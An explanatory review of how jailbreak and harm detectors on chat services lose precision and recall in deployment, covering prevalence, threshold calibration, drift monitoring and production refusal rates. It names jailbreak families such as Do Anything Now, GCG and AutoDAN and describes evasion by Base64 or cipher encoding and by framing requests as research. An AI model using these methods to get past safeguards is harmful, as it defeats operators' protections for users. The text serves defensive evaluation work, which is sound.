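A detector that did well on a test set can do worse on a live service for two reasons. Harmful messages are much rarer in live traffic, so false alarms make up more of what the detector flags, even if it judges each message as well as before. The harmless messages also differ from the harmless prompts in test sets and often get higher scores, so the detector flags a larger share of them. An operator can calculate the effect of rarity, but has to run the detector on real messages to find out how they score.

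### Rarity

Write π for the prevalence of harm, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all messages, a share πR are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F are harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful share divided by the total:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. In each row, the detector scores 100,000 messages.

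| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 7% | 6,300 | 4,650 | 57.5% | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The detector's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC are the same in all three rows, but its F1 falls by 22 points when prevalence drops from 50% to 7%, and almost to zero at 0.1%. Prevalence is close to 50% in the prompts that Meta labelled for Llama Guard and close to 7% in ToxicChat. A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic for one type of serious harm on a commercial service.

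F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence therefore can't be compared directly. About 13% of the ToxicChat prompts that Liu and colleagues used to compare guard models are toxic. At that prevalence, the imaginary detector would have an F1 of 0.81, 12 points below its score on a balanced set. Prevalence alone can produce a gap of that size between a curated set and ToxicChat, without any difference in how users write.

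Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what would help:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The left side is the odds that a flagged message is harmful. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by R/F, which is 18 for this detector. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 18 to 999, or about 1 to 56. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only from 18 to 20, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 900. With that lower rate, the detector would make about 100 false alarms in 100,000 messages alongside its 90 correct flags, for a precision of 47% and an F1 of 0.62.

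On a test set with 50% toxic messages, the same cut in the false-positive rate raises F1 only from 0.92 to 0.95. Measuring such a low rate also requires many harmless messages, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) show that a detector's precision falls when unwanted email is rare. They trained BERT to recognise phishing and spam and tested it on a set of emails, about half of which were unwanted. Its false-positive rate was 0.8% and its precision was 99.2%. When they reweighted the results to match an inbox where 2% of emails are unwanted, the false-positive rate stayed at 0.8%, but precision fell to 70.7%.

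### Thresholds set on curated prompts

This arithmetic assumes that the false-positive rate measured in the test holds on the live service. Detectors can make almost no false alarms on curated prompts. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes a test on five sets of harmless material: mathematics problems at two levels, programming exercises, science questions and the curated instructions in Dolly. With one of the two language models it was tested on, the SingProbe detector flagged 0.08% of the queries and 0.01% of the replies. Few messages on a chat service are written like mathematics problems, so these rates are weak evidence about live traffic.

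Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens to a threshold when the harmless messages change. They studied detectors that look for jailbreaks by examining what happens inside the chat model as it processes a prompt:

- MTK compares the model's activations for a prompt with those for 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious, and looks for unusual patterns across the model's layers.
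- The linear probe learns from the activations for the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters, with the gradients for safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.

They added windowed perplexity as a baseline. It flags any prompt containing a passage that a language model predicts poorly, whether or not the prompt is harmful. They ran all five on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

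For each combination, the researchers scored 200 Dolly prompts and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded. If harmless prompts from real users scored like Dolly prompts, the detectors would flag about 5% of them too. The table shows the percentage of harmless ToxicChat prompts the detectors actually flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
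| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

MTK's false-positive rate was two to five times the target. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target too. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which was also the only combination to meet the target on ToxicChat. It did so by flagging almost nothing, and caught only 3.7% of the jailbreaks.

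A threshold based on 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. They also reset MTK's threshold using ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. These thresholds produced fewer false alarms on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the small sample wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak signs made little difference. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either of them.

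The experiment exaggerates the gap for MTK and the linear probe because their harmless reference prompts include 300 from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore score as especially safe, and the threshold ends up too low. But GradSafe and the perplexity baseline don't use those reference prompts, and both exceeded the target false-alarm rate on every chat model. Perplexity carries no information about harm, so real prompts must be less predictable as text than Dolly's. Typos, pasted code and switches between languages could contribute, but the researchers did not test this.

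### What it costs to reset the threshold

An operator can use real messages to reset the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, which brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4% but lowered recall. For some of the combinations, the table gives the average percentage recall across twelve families of jailbreaks under three thresholds.

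| Detector and chat model | AUROC | 5% of Dolly | 5% of ToxicChat | 1% of ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.935 | 96.5 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.962 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 0.950 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.938 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.937 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 22.0 |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 0.930 | 77.2 | 52.9 | 26.8 |

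Much of the recall under the Dolly threshold came from flagging too many prompts of every kind. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of real prompts, none of the detectors that examine the model's internals averaged above 41.6% recall. The one with the highest AUROC, MTK on Llama-3, caught only 17.4% of the jailbreaks.

A detector can have a high AUROC and such low recall because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. If all the prompts in an attack family get about the same score, higher than 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC for that family is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would miss the whole family, while one that flags 7% would catch all of it. Something close to this happened with SAA, a family of jailbreaks that append a suffix to the request. MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA. It caught 11.4%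 of these prompts when it flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%.

The following calculation combines the two causes of false alarms. Suppose that 1.75% of messages are jailbreaks, as in ToxicChat, and that MTK on Llama-2 catches them at the same rate as the study's attacks. An operator who trusted the Dolly test would expect a recall of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which give a precision of 26%. At the actual false-positive rate of 23.6%, precision is 7%. Resetting the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on ToxicChat raises precision to 16%.

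Tightening the threshold further doesn't necessarily improve precision. With a threshold set for 1% of ToxicChat, this detector's recall falls slightly faster than its false alarms, so precision drops to 14%. For the linear probe on Llama-3, the same change raises precision from 29% to about 65%, but that estimate is based on only two false alarms among 500 harmless prompts.

Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference prompts can help it catch that attack but make it miss more attacks of other kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average recall for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA recall also fell.

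### How far the result extends

The four chat models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the detectors are research prototypes. The thresholds of guard models and moderation APIs may transfer better to real traffic. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect themselves for some chat models, so the comparison is not a fair ranking of the detectors. MTK's figures may overstate its performance, because the random seeds in its public release gave the best or second-best average AUROC out of about 50 runs on each chat model.

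Automatic tools labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless, and they miss some harmful ones. A detector that correctly flagged one of those would appear to raise a false alarm. These labelling errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap. For a false-alarm rate of 5% to look like 20%, about one in six of the prompts labelled harmless would have to be harmful, which is more than any estimate for WildChat supports. The gap was also just as large in ToxicChat, where people labelled most of the borderline prompts.

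Recall in this study measures how often a detector recognises an attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have worked. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful and found that only three contained harm somebody could act on. The attackers were not trying to evade the detectors, so recall could be lower against attackers who do.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports the same kind of gap for detectors that track risk over a whole conversation. The researchers set thresholds to catch 90% of risky conversations in a synthetic benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, excluding any with words associated with unsafe content. One detector flagged 11.6% of these conversations. After the researchers paraphrased the benchmark to make it less uniform and reset the threshold, the same detector flagged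 20.0%. A version trained to ignore the style of its data sources flagged none. Thresholds can therefore carry over to real conversations, at least for false alarms, when a detector relies less on surface style.

The subject and length of a message also affect how often a detector raises false alarms. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a small classifier trained on safety data on harmless prompts from several sources. The classifier rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Most English conversations in WildChat open with a writing request, so this kind of error could account for most of the false alarms on a similar service. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of probe, when trained on short prompts, flagged too many long ones. Few curated test prompts are long enough to reveal this problem.

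### Choosing a threshold for traffic that changes

Conformal calibration gives a formal guarantee about false alarms, on one condition. Bista and colleagues used it on their email detectors. The operator collects n harmless messages and records their scores. For each new message x, the method counts how many of those scores are at least as high as the new one, and calculates

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as that of x) / (n + 1)

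The detector flags a message if p(x) is at most the limit α. With 2,000 harmless emails and a limit of 1%, it flags an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high as it did. If new harmless messages come from the same source as the old ones, the false-positive rate is at most 1% on average.

The guarantee does not cover recall. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older general-purpose model, to rate emails, an ordinary threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 4.0%. Conformal calibration cut this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Both models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so there were few possible thresholds, and the nearest safe one could be far stricter than necessary. Averaging three GPT-4o ratings per email produced more distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%. Operators who ask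 a language model for a harmfulness score can expect the same problem.

Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 harmless examples to set a detector's threshold. With 100, their BERT detector's false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, but it varied so much between samples that the rate for an individual threshold could exceed the 1% limit.

Calibrating on more harmless examples doesn't help if they come from a different source than the live traffic. The researchers calibrated BERT on harmless emails from Enron and tested it on harmless emails from SpamAssassin. The false alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. In theory, the rate can rise to α + ε, where α is the intended limit and ε is the total variation distance between the old harmless messages and the new ones. This distance is the largest difference in how often the two sources produce messages of any given kind. GradSafe had a false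 alarm rate of 30.4% on ToxicChat with a threshold meant to give 5%, which implies that ε between Dolly and ToxicChat is about 0.25 or more, so a guarantee based on Dolly would be of little use on that traffic.

Precision is harder to guarantee than the false-positive rate because it must be estimated from flagged messages, which are much scarcer than harmless ones. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labelled examples an operator needs for an 80% chance of certifying a precision of at least 90%. If the true precision is 95%, certifying one category takes 179 flagged examples, and certifying fifty categories at once takes 450 for each. If the true precision is 91%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. On a service where the detector flags 0.05% of messages for a category, collecting even 450 examples means running it on about 900,000 messages.

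Traffic can also drift after the operator has set a threshold, when users find new tasks for the chatbot or a news event changes what they ask about. A drift monitor can warn the operator without labels. Leong tested one that compares a detector's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample and raises a warning when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is too wide.

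Drift monitors also need to be calibrated on realistic data. Leong's monitor gave false warnings 4.3% of the time on harmless prompts like those used to calibrate it, but 23.4% of the time on a harmless mixture that included code, fiction and longer conversations. Recalibrating it on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong built the mixture from existing datasets and tested only one classifier on it, so the figures may differ on live traffic.

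A monitor like this is also not sensitive enough to detect most changes in rare harms. In Leong's simulations, the new kind of message had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor reliably detected it. A method that accumulates small differences over time could detect a 4% share, but it needed more than 900 messages and raised constant false warnings in one of two runs on the harmless mixture. Neither method would be likely to detect a rise in harmful messages from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, even though that would greatly change the operator's workload.

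Averages can also hide changes in a single category. In an experiment on online comments in *DriftGuard* (2026), a change in comments involving harm to identity groups did not trigger the monitor for overall drift but did trigger a separate one. The estimated risk of missing toxic comments rose slightly, although the average toxicity score hardly changed.

Even a timely drift warning doesn't tell the operator whether the detector has become less accurate. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), drift monitors typically track inputs, scores or an accuracy estimate made without labels, while operators need to know how often the detector agrees with their own policy. To measure that, a person or another model has to label recent messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, point out that privacy commitments can forbid this. Some services don't let staff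 read user messages, and some also forbid analysis by a second model. Such an operator may have to rely on public data such as WildChat, even though its users differ from the operator's own.

### Rates reported from production

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, appeared in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within limits on false alarms. They allowed added refusals on at most 0.5% of multi-turn queries from WildChat, and on at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries and of prompts from OR-Bench, a curated set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.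 Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant in its summary of the work.

For later versions, Cunningham and colleagues compared refusals on WildChat with refusals on Anthropic's own traffic. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A third system used two classifiers, one of which was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. This system refused 0.036% of production traffic. Testing on WildChat therefore led to overestimates of the production rate, whereas testing on Dolly had led to severe underestimates in the jailbreak study. WildChat's anonymous users may have asked about weapons more often than Claude's customers do, in which case some of the extra refusals on WildChat were correct.

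The final system ran as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, scoring messages without blocking any. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the research paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Nobody reports labelling the flagged queries, so the figure doesn't separate false alarms from correct flags.

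Because nearly all queries are harmless, the system's false-positive rate would be only about 0.05% even if every flag were wrong. That is a hundredth of the 5% in many academic tests, partly because the system looks for only one narrow kind of harm, help with certain weapons. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is unknown. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get such help and the system caught 90% of them, 100,000 queries would produce 50 flags, of which nine would be correct. The other 41, about four in five, would be false alarms despite the low false-positive rate.

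The rate can be much higher in the system's first stage, where a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that makes the final decision. The overall rate also may not show problems for particular users. In earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. The company said that its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). A separate safeguard, which restricted work on developing frontier language models, was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The 5% can't be compared with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5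 because it counts whole sessions and covers more subjects.

Many of Fable 5's false alarms were intentional. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. At launch, the company also blocked almost every biology query. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later wrote a more detailed policy with explicit exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology queries that the system passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Both the narrower policy and the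 more accurate classifier contributed to that reduction, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for the next version, Fable 5.1, than at Fable 5's launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

With Fable 5, a curated test set also triggered far more false alarms than ordinary traffic. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written to measure what a model knows, but only 55.56% when testers counted the safeguards' refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must therefore have stopped roughly two in five questions, compared with fewer than one in twenty sessions on the live service. Much of the test consists of advanced biology and chemistry questions, which most users rarely ask.

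## How do users who try to get round the rules change what a detector sees?

The prompts in a test set are fixed, but users can reword a request that a chatbot refuses. Some post the wordings that work, and other people copy them, often with small changes. A detector on a live service therefore influences the prompts it later receives, because users abandon the wordings it blocks and share the ones it misses.

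If a detector catches 95% of the ways to word a forbidden request and attempts are independent, a user who tries ten wordings has a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a user who tries fifty has a 92% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a detector that catches one variant will often catch the next. But once one person finds a wording that works, others can reuse it, so recall on later traffic can fall well below 95%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

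Jailbreaks spread most easily when they work with any request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls these universal jailbreaks and divides each prompt into an exploit, meant to disable the chatbot's rules, and a payload, the harmful request. In 2023, the website JailbreakChat published exploits with a blank for the payload, and its users voted on which ones worked. The researchers recovered 76 exploits from archived copies of the site.

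### Jailbreaks in the logs

The developers of *WildChat*, where many jailbreaks are copies from the internet, counted the seven most common.

| Jailbreak | Times used | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9 |
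| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2 |

Narotica was the most used jailbreak in the table, but another had more users. Narotica accounts for 40% of all uses but only about 16% of users, if nobody used more than one of the seven. A detector that recognised only Narotica would therefore have 40% recall on these 9,845 prompts.

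The last column, which the developers call a success rate, is the share of replies that Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation API flagged. A jailbreak would therefore count as a failure if the chatbot politely explained how to commit a crime and both detectors missed it, but could count as a success if the chatbot swore while answering a harmless question. The jailbreaks meant for erotica may look especially effective because these detectors recognise sexual content easily. Do Anything Now has a much lower rate, perhaps because it worked less well on ChatGPT or because more of its users asked for something mild.

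### Copies and leakage

Ordinary prompts also repeat. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations, and removing near-duplicates left 384,336. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used a different method, which cut WildChat from about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) reduced the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from 777,000 to 295,000 by removing prompts that probably came from scripts.

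These totals depend heavily on what counts as a copy. In 13,197 WildChat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 5.8% duplicates with exact matching and 31.3% with a method that tolerates small differences. Exact matching would miss a copied jailbreak if the user changed only the request inside it.

The problem is worse in WildChat's later, larger release. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter for repeated phrases that cut the release's English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that conversation and user counts rose sharply after September 2024, as did templated prompts that look automated. To produce the public version, WildChat's makers removed 1.54 million conversations as toxic, nearly a third of the full release's roughly 4.7 million.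 Because so much of the traffic looks automated, that fraction is not a reliable measure of how many people asked for something toxic.

Copies also inflate test scores, as they may have done on ToxicChat. If a prompt has ten copies and a researcher splits the data randomly in half, there is a 99.8% chance that both halves contain a copy.

Two common precautions don't fully solve this. Putting all of a user's messages on the same side of the split would still leave copies of Narotica on both sides, because 211 people used it. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones would also leave some overlap. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that prompts on Chatbot Arena, one of the sites behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, often repeat from one month to the next. Grouping prompts by similarity before splitting them, as Hu and colleagues did, deals with the problem more directly.

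Whether to remove copies of a jailbreak prompt depends on what the operator wants to measure. An operator who wants to know what share of jailbreak attempts a detector stops should count every attempt, including the copies. To estimate how the detector will handle the next jailbreak, the operator should count each wording once and keep its variants out of the training data.

### User-written and machine-generated attacks

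Piet and colleagues used the exploits from JailbreakChat to study how quickly a detector goes out of date. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts. They drew ten jailbreaks from the site for each day. Half of the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Another 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Nearly all the exploits came without a harmful request, so the researchers added requests from existing datasets. The exploits are real, but their frequency is simulated and most of the requests come from curated data.

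A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels prevented most of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. A detector retrained on human labels caught the same share, and one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. Retraining on its own labels worked because the exploits changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly. When it started with only a week of human labels, its own labels were less reliable, and it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks even at a higher false-positive rate of 0.3%.

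The retrained detector had much more trouble with attacks generated by algorithms. GCG and AutoDAN are programs that search for text that makes a language model comply, and their results can look very different from anything people share on forums. Piet and colleagues combined 56 of these attacks with 50 harmful requests, and about three quarters of the resulting prompts drew a harmful reply. The detector caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

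The researchers also built a detector that checks what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. When a reply is harmful, a language model separates the exploit from the harmful request. The system then tries the exploit with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and flags it if the replies contain at least five types of harm. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It also caught 95.9% of the successful user-written jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector relies on OpenAI's API to recognise harmful replies, so it would miss an exploit that produces harm the API doesn't detect.

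A test on jailbreaks collected from users estimates how well a detector handles people who copy what they find online. A test on machine-generated attacks comes closer to measuring how it handles a determined attacker with technical skill and computing power. Piet and colleagues left such attacks out of their main dataset because they considered them rarer, expensive and dependent on expertise. That assumption was safer in 2023 than it is now, because language models can now write attacks too. The low recall that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on many attack families is mainly evidence about determined attackers. For evidence about ordinary users, the prompts that people copied into WildChat are more relevant.

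### Guard models on unfamiliar attacks

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly avoid openly harmful language, for example by presenting a request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

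Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some models because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a model that allows nearly every prompt scores much higher on the public set. The last two columns of the table give estimates of recall based on the paper's totals, assuming that each model allowed harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets.

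| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

The top three models got much worse at catching harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it missed most of the attacks in both sets and its recall hardly changed, so most of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. Young recommends models with a small gap between the two accuracies for services that expect new attacks. But a small gap is a poor reason to choose a detector that catches only half of the attacks, whether familiar or new.

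One of the published examples of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. An employee might ask that for good reasons, so a guard model that allows it isn't necessarily failing. Young also wrote the new prompts around styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, so they don't show how often real users would get past a guard model. He suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

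Fomin's experiment better isolates the effect of unfamiliar data because it varies only what the detector saw in training. He trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. AUROC was 0.996 on new examples from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when he left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. In the same comparison on three other language models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

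Copied attacks don't explain this drop, because Fomin found no malicious prompts shared between datasets. A more likely cause is that 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can learn, for instance, that anything formatted like a company email is safe. A separate classifier identified the dataset an example came from with 96.6% accuracy. But removing the features that identified datasets didn't eliminate the drop, and neither did six other standard remedies.

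The name of an attack type is also a poor guide to how well the probe will detect it. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench.

Even the best guard models can fail when users disguise their requests. *TRACE* includes attacks that encode the request with a simple cipher or in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text. PolyGuard, the best of the 18 models at judging TRACE's prompts overall, had an F1 of 29.9% when judging chatbots' answers to these encoded prompts. YuFeng-XGuard, another strong model, scored 35.2%.

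Other results are more encouraging. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard model, Arbiter, that caught 96.15% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak after training on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. But Ai2 produced both datasets, so the jailbreaks may resemble the training data more than jailbreaks from an unrelated source would. Arbiter's F1 was 97.6%, but flagging every prompt would score about 95%, because about 90% of the prompts in the version of WildJailbreak used in this test are malicious.

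*Conf-Guard* (2026) tests a detector for attacks spread over several turns. It sets the detector's threshold using ten attack strategies and tests it on three others. The threshold's statistical guarantee sometimes fails, but the paper finds the detector fairly robust overall. New attacks therefore don't always cause a severe drop in performance, and the size of the drop depends on how much they differ from the attacks the detector has seen.

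Operators can also shorten the time a new attack stays unfamiliar to the detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guard model of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak from customer reports, internal tests, research papers and forums. Language models work out how the jailbreak changes a request's wording and apply the same changes to other requests, both harmful and harmless. The harmless ones are meant to keep the guard model from learning to flag the style itself. For example, one jailbreak disguised requests in classical Chinese, which people also use for innocent messages.

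An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without anyone taking over. These figures cover only threats that Sangfor knew about, and people still have to find new jailbreaks because the company considers automatic discovery unreliable.

### Hostile feedback

When a service learns from users' reports, hostile users can also affect its detector by reporting polite replies as offensive and approving offensive ones. Meta faced this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users marked 0.16% of the larger version's replies as rude or inappropriate.

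*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) introduced a benchmark for training safety classifiers on labels from a mixture of helpful and hostile users. In a variety of settings, looking for users whose labels were consistently suspicious worked better than judging each label alone, because a hostile user tends to mislabel many examples.

Feedback from the real deployment was unreliable, though not mainly because of hostile users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check 2,272 replies that users had reported as inappropriate. The crowdworkers judged 45.8% of these replies to be good. The share was 50.0% in conversations that Meta classed as adversarial and 44.0% in the rest, so ordinary users' reports were nearly as doubtful as those from supposedly hostile users. Users and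 crowdworkers may have had different ideas of what was inappropriate.

User reports also covered at most about one in twenty inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers considered 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, but users reported only 0.1%, and nearly half of those were good. Reported replies were still less likely to be good than replies without feedback, 82.5% of which crowdworkers judged good. An operator could therefore use reports to choose which messages to review, but they aren't reliable enough to use as labels.

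### How many flagged users are adversarial?

Meta classed about a quarter of BlenderBot 3's conversations as adversarial, using a broad rule that covered any conversation in which a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. One flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. Crowdworkers judged only 23% of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate and 45.5% good. Some of these users were surely testing the chatbot's limits, but others may have sworn once or mentioned a sensitive subject.

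Most people whose messages get flagged on newer chatbots may not be trying to evade anything. Piet and colleagues checked 1,200 WildChat prompts to which the model Mistral had given a reply that OpenAI's API flagged, and found that only 54 (4.5%) were universal jailbreaks. That count leaves out jailbreaks that Mistral refused and role-play prompts written for a single purpose, so the share of users trying to get round the rules could be considerably higher. In ToxicChat, whose annotators defined jailbreaks more broadly, about a quarter of the toxic prompts were jailbreaks.

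Schneider and colleagues read 500 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which at least one turn had a high toxicity score. They concluded that the models seldom produced toxic content unless users asked for it or provoked it. Erotica gets flagged, but asking for it isn't an attempt to evade a rule if the model will write it when asked directly. Many of the models in that dataset had fewer restrictions than ChatGPT, so their users had less need for jailbreaks.

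WildChat's seven common jailbreaks account for at most about 6% of its flagged user messages. OpenAI's API flagged about 160,000 user messages, and people used the seven prompts 9,845 times. The 6% figure assumes the API flagged every use. Counting rarer jailbreaks would raise the share, and so would counting later requests in the same conversation, which can look like ordinary requests because the jailbreak came several messages earlier.

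## When does the rest of the conversation change what a message means?

A jailbreak prompt can change how later messages should be read. Earlier messages in harmless conversations can also do this, because people leave out what they have already said.

### Kinds of context

At least five kinds of context can change how harmful a message is. The quoted messages in this list are invented.

- Earlier turns settle what "Now make it meaner" asks for. The draft might be a comic speech for a friend's birthday or a message to an unpopular classmate.
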